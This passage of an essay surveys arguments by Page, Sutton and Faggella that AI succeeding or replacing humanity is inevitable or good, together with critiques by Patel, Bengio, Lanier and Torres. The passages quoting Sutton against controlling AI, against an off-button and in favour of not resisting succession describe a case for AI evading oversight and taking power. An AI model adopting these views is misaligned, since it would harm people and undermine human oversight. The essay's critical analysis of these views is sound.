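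Goertzel kept his cosmic outlook. In a January 2012 dialogue about AI with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, he said that some goals are stupid because they are "out of harmony with the Cosmos" (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*). He also returned to the idea of a steward. *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* lists his paper on whether humanity should build a "Global AI Nanny" to delay the Singularity until people understand it better. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) concluded that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments had some logical basis but often exaggerated the danger.

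In December 2004, a few months after his essay, Yudkowsky wrote that what mattered was "the survival of humane life". By his definition of "humane", people could become something no longer human and still preserve what he valued, but a universe full of paperclips would preserve none of it. He later lost confidence that anyone could build the machine he had described, and in 2022 he wrote that coherent extrapolated volition was far too complex for a first attempt at advanced AI.

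## Later defenders of replacement by AI, and their critics

In 2004 the members of SL4 argued about minds that none of them could build. In 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page, who had far better means of building such minds, defended the idea of machines succeeding humanity late into the night at a party.

### Page and Musk

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes watching Page and Elon Musk debate the future of AI into the small hours while a growing circle of guests listened. Tegmark had recently co-founded the Future of Life Institute to promote research on AI safety. Page held that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything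 people care about. At times Page called Musk "specieist", meaning that Musk treated some forms of life as inferior just because they were made of silicon. According to a Business Insider report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), this happened at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, and Musk answered that yes, he was "pro-human".

Musk gave a harsher version in court in April 2026. He testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page replied that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives" (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*).

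In Tegmark's account Page forecasts that free digital minds will turn out well, while in Musk's he makes a value judgement, that it wouldn't matter if people died. Musk had reasons to remember the harsher version, since he was suing OpenAI, which he had co-founded. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft. Tegmark was not neutral either, since Musk had pledged money to his institute's research programme that January, but this makes his milder account of Page more believable. Both accounts could still be accurate, because Page may have counted a future of happy machines without people as a good outcome.

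Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a specieist. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024) quotes Sam Altman, Musk's co-founder, as calling Yudkowsky's role in the decision to start OpenAI "critical", and as writing that Yudkowsky may have done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of human-level AI. If either account is right, alarm about machine successors helped create another company trying to build them.

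### Equal regard for all minds

Page's accusation appeals to a respectable principle. If two minds think and feel alike, it seems arbitrary to care about only one of them because of what it is made of. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this to the distant future, arguing that a utilitarian who wants to maximize total welfare and weighs all sentient beings equally has no built-in reason to prefer a future dominated by biological humans to one dominated by highly intelligent AIs. But according to the post, human extinction would still be terrible for the people alive at the time, even if the AIs that replaced them mattered just as much.

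That second point limits what equal regard can justify. If people and machines count equally, a machine that kills eight billion people has wronged eight billion of its equals. Under this principle, machines may not mistreat people, for the same reason that people may not mistreat conscious machines. Musk could have accepted the principle and still asked his question.

The principle also covers only machines that have experiences. Tegmark recalls that at dinner earlier that evening, Page had dismissed as a red herring the question of whether machines would necessarily be conscious. But if the machines feel nothing, preferring humans is not unfair to them.

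### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton has defended succession in more detail. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward that Hibbard wanted to use, and he received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in 2025. Tegmark counts him among the "digital utopians" and thinks Moravec's *Mind Children* inspired a generation of them.

Sutton spoke at the AI safety conference that Tegmark's institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. In *Creating Human-level AI*, a set of slides apparently from that talk, he used Moravec's chart of growing computing power and gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. He complained that many in the audience were trying to make slavery work. He defined a slave as one who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them, so he argued that superintelligent slaves would be superintelligent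 adversaries. He wanted people to share power with AIs instead, and the first step was "Lose your sense of entitlement".

By that definition, the machine Yudkowsky had hoped to build is not a slave, because it would want to help people and nobody would have to force it. Sutton's warning about adversaries applies to the plan Vinge had criticised, of locking up a superintelligence that wants to get out, but not to a machine that wants to help. There may still be something wrong with creating a mind that wants to serve.

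In July 2023 Sutton went further. Lovely reports him as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He told Lovely that biological extinction was not the point, because humanity's understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans". In September 2025 he set out his reasons to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all humanity, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
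2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession to AIs or AI-augmented people is inevitable. He called the four steps "clear and sure to happen", though in his slides he had given a 10% chance that nobody would ever create human-level AI. If each step has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of holding, which is high enough to take seriously but too low to call succession inevitable.

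The fourth step is also less obvious than it looks, because the cleverest people seldom hold the most power. Sutton has a better case if the gap in intelligence between AI and humans is as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees, though chimpanzees have survived. His conclusion also allows for augmented people, so it could come true through people being augmented, without anyone dying or being replaced.

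Patel accepted all four steps but disputed how people should feel about the result. Sutton had suggested that people could choose whether to see AIs as offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel answered that kinship was a bad guide to how to feel. The Nazis were human, yet anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing them power. When Sutton said he was open to change because humanity's record was poor, Patel replied that a Russian tired of the tsar would still have been wise to ask what change the revolutionaries had in mind.

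These replies apply to any heir, human or not. Moravec had presented the machines' kinship with people as a fact. If kinship is only a choice, as Sutton thinks, it gives people who choose differently no reason to welcome the machines.

Sutton also invited people to take "the point of view of the universe". In the first of the four great stages he described, dust became stars. Then came planets, life, and now designed things. He called living things replicators, meaning that they can copy themselves without understanding how they work, as people do when they have children. Designed minds would be different because their makers would understand them and could change them deliberately.

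Today's AI fits this scheme badly. Developers train their systems on enormous amounts of data, and Lovely writes that no one really understands how the results work. Sutton's own slides recommended designing only general principles and letting computation and data determine the rest. That method has been very successful, but its products resemble Sutton's replicators in the way he cared about, because people can make them without understanding them. A later stage also isn't better merely because it comes later, since runaway nanomachines that ate the biosphere would be a new stage too.

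### Whether succession has to be voluntary

Towards the end of the interview, Patel compared AIs to children whose parents try to raise them to be honest and decent without planning their careers. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to teach, but he agreed that people might teach general principles. He added that it was very important for any change to be voluntary "rather than imposed on people".

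It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. If succession must be voluntary, people can refuse it, which they couldn't do if it were inevitable. Sutton could say that succession will happen anyway and that he only hopes people will consent, but then he has no reason to tell those who refuse that they shouldn't resist.

The following month *The Wall Street Journal* published an essay on people in AI who are untroubled by the thought of machines pushing humanity aside, and called them "Cheerful Apocalyptics". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces passages in which Sutton again compares AIs with children, and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. No decent parent would, but parents do want somebody to stop a grown son who is about to poison the water supply, and they don't love him any less for it. People can likewise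 want to be able to stop a dangerous machine without wanting to own it.

In the essay, Sutton is asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. He said there was nothing sacred about human DNA, and that most species go extinct eventually. If people really were "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be, he thought their extinction would be OK. But the fact that most species go extinct doesn't justify wiping one out, just as the fact that people die doesn't justify murder. Like Yudkowsky in 1996, Sutton accepted extinction only on a condition. His condition is hard to meet, because a few billion people on one planet can't hold back much of a universe this large.

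Sutton has continued to make the case. In Shanghai in September 2025, he said that fear of AI was being stoked by organisations and people who benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Some may be doing so, but people who build AI also benefit when the public doesn't fear it, and Sutton has worked for a start-up trying to build human-level AI. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and urged people to embrace it with courage and pride.

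Effective accelerationism, an online movement that opposes slowing AI down, also treats technological progress as inevitable. Not all of its supporters expect or want AI to replace humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen, perhaps the best known of them, shares Sutton's dislike of restraint but makes a far more comforting forecast, arguing that AI will improve everything people care about.

### Faggella's worthy successor

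Daniel Faggella, who hosts *The Trajectory*, a podcast about what should come after humanity, thinks humanity should be replaced only by what he calls a "worthy successor". In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, he interviewed Sutton for a series on the idea. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* quotes him defining such a successor as a mind beyond the human, with such ability and moral worth that anyone "would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, run the government and decide the future of life. He thinks that creating one should ultimately be the only moral aim of artificial general intelligence, and that it should have more moral value than all of humanity put together.

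Faggella's position is more careful than Sutton's in one way. A machine that only made paperclips would be a successor, but hardly anyone would call it worthy, so Faggella has a reason to oppose building it. He also has to say what makes a successor worthy, a question that someone who thinks replacement is inevitable can avoid.

His definition doesn't require anybody to die. A person might gladly let a wise machine run the government and expect to live very well under it. Getting from there to human extinction requires a further assumption, either that people would be in the way or that the successor's greater value entitles it to their share of the world. De Garis had made the second assumption when he ranked artilects above people, and it is no sounder here. If the successor and people are both valuable, a future with both is better than a future with the successor alone, unless keeping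 people means giving up a great deal.

A further danger arises if the builders can't tell whether their machine is conscious. Suppose it would be worth a thousand times as much as humanity if it were conscious, and nothing if it weren't. A builder who multiplied value by probability would hand over the world once he thought the chance of consciousness was above 0.1%. If it would be worth a million times as much, the threshold would fall to one in a million. He would therefore need less evidence of consciousness the more valuable he thought a conscious successor would be. Faggella's word "gladly" suggests a much higher standard, but nobody yet has a test that could meet it.

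### What the critics object to

In his 2024 essay for Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander started from Page's quarrel with Musk and asked which human traits the successors would need. This is a better question than whether people should favour humans over AI, because the answer may differ from one machine to another. Consciousness seems to be the minimum. Bostrom feared heirs who did nothing but dull, repetitive work, which suggests that the successors would also need something like friendship, curiosity or play.

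Any such list of traits is hard to get right, because one that is too short lets through minds whose lives hardly anyone would want, and one that is too long lets through only people. It also leaves out how the successors came to power, so a society of conscious, affectionate, music-loving machines could pass the test even if its founders had killed everyone on Earth.

The *Journal*'s essayist accused the cheerful apocalyptics of making two value judgements, one a distaste for the human body and the other a version of "might makes right". The second charge fits Sutton's question about why smarter AIs shouldn't become more powerful, but not his remark that change should be voluntary, since someone who believes that might makes right would see no need for anyone's consent.

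Jaron Lanier, who had criticised the "cybernetic totalism" of such people in 2000, told the essayist that he now heard these ideas constantly at dinners and parties with AI researchers. In *The New Yorker* in March 2025 he had mentioned a "crazy" idea going round AI conferences, that having children makes people care too much about the human species. He said some researchers regarded this commitment as a "mind virus" and thought people should get out of the way. Lanier thought that few people believed this, but that those who did held very influential positions.

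Moravec and Finney had asked people to feel towards machines as parents feel towards children, so it is odd that the researchers Lanier describes apparently distrust parents for feeling that way about their actual children. Having a child may well bias a person in favour of humanity's survival, but a career in AI may also bias a person, and neither fact shows who is right.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, reacted more sharply. He told Lovely that Page and Sutton wanted to play "dice with humanity's future", and that this should be a crime. When Lovely asked what he would outlaw, he named attempts to build AI systems that could overpower people and that had "their own self-interest by design". Under his proposal, people could still argue for succession but could not impose it on others.

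### Killing everyone, and having no more people

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, in which there are no more people. Almost everyone agrees that the process is bad if it involves suffering or early death, but people disagree about whether the state is bad as well.

On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad. Suppose a superintelligence persuades everybody, with good arguments and no pressure, to stop having children. Humanity dies out over about 120 years, and nobody dies early. On an equivalence view, nothing bad has happened. If the same machine kills everybody with drones and engineered germs, it causes the worst catastrophe possible, because no other could have as many victims. If it kills everyone instantly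 and painlessly, whether that is bad depends on whether death harms a person who never notices it.

On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because it prevents whatever would have come afterwards. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy, but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and the third was much greater than the difference between the first and the second, because only the third prevents all future generations. Others are concerned about the loss of art, science and friendship, or of the only beings known to act on moral reasons.

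Torres's third group, the pro-extinctionists, think it would be better if there were no people, usually because life contains so much suffering or because people do so much damage to other species. Most still condemn killing. David Benatar, for example, accepts only an extinction in which people stop having children. Sutton and Faggella have different reasons, since they want the universe to contain more and greater minds.

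Torres mostly holds an equivalence view and doubts that a superintelligence would kill everyone. But Torres thinks such an event would be even worse than the deaths alone would make it. In ordinary disasters, people comfort one another with the thought that it isn't the end of the world. People who knew humanity was about to end would lose that comfort, along with the hope that anything they valued would outlast them.

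The distinction helps to sort out the arguments for succession. Let D be the badness of everyone's death, L the value of the future that humanity would have had, and s the share of that value which the successors supply instead. If machines kill everyone and carry on, the total loss is

D + (1 − s) · L

On an equivalence view, L drops out and the loss is D, however splendid the successors are. On a further-loss view that counts only welfare, s equals 1 if the successors are as happy as people would have been, so the loss is again D. If L consists of specifically human things, such as our friendships and jokes, s may stay near 0 even if the machines flourish.

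Trouble starts when s is greater than 1, because the successors' extra value can then cancel the deaths. Some longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, estimate that the universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. Count each of them as one life, and each of the eight billion people now alive as one life too. D is then 8 × 10⁹, L is 10⁵⁸, and killing everyone comes out ahead as soon as

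s > 1 + (8 × 10⁹)/10⁵⁸ = 1 + 8 × 10⁻⁴⁹

By this calculation, the trade would be justified if the successors' future were better than humanity's by even one part in 10⁴⁸. Most longtermists would surely refuse it, but to do so they need a rule against killing, which the calculation doesn't include.

### Torres's charge against those who warn of extinction

The same sum shows why a person can dread one superintelligence and welcome another. A paperclip machine makes s equal to 0 and wastes the whole 10⁵⁸, while a worthy successor wastes none of it. Torres therefore charges that some people who campaign against human extinction would be glad to see *Homo sapiens* replaced, and that their use of the word "human" hides this.

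Torres cites Bostrom's definition of humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which a superintelligence could satisfy after killing everyone. Torres also cites the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who use "human" to include any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Two people can therefore agree that humanity must not go extinct while one of them works to create the species that will replace ours. According to Arc, Torres also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares, despite their talk of a worldwide ban, think a benevolent superintelligence might be feasible one day.

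The complaint about wording is fair, and anyone who warns of extinction should say which kind they mean. But Greaves and MacAskill state their definition openly. Hoping for a benevolent superintelligence also differs from hoping for replacement, because a benevolent one could leave people as they are.

Torres's own equivalence view makes the charge harder to defend. If everyone freely turned into something no longer human, and nobody suffered or died early, nothing bad would have happened on that view. Torres therefore has to object that the change would not really be free. This is a serious worry, since people who wanted to stay human might have to live among far more powerful neighbours who had changed. It would justify demanding firm protection for them, but it wouldn't show that the people who warn about a murderous machine secretly want what it would do.

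### How many people would accept replacement

Nobody knows how common these views are. People cite a figure of 5 to 10% for those working in AI, but it doesn't appear to come from a sound survey with a known sample and wording. Lanier's impression is informed, but he gives no numbers and has opposed this outlook for a quarter of a century.

The surveys that Lovely cites did not measure views on replacement by AI. In 2022 nearly half of the machine learning researchers in one survey gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, but researchers who predict this may be horrified by it. In all but one survey from 2023, more Americans than not thought that AI could threaten humanity's existence. When pollsters asked whether people wanted AI at or beyond the human level, which they rarely did, strong majorities in the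 United States and Britain said no. These respondents are unlikely to want such machines as successors, but they may have been thinking about their jobs when they answered.

A useful survey would have to be fairly large, choose researchers at random, and ask separately about killing, replacement and transformation. If seven out of a hundred researchers said yes, the true share could easily be anywhere from 3% to 14%. Even a precise survey would count the head of a laboratory the same as a first-year student, but Lanier was worried about the people at the top.
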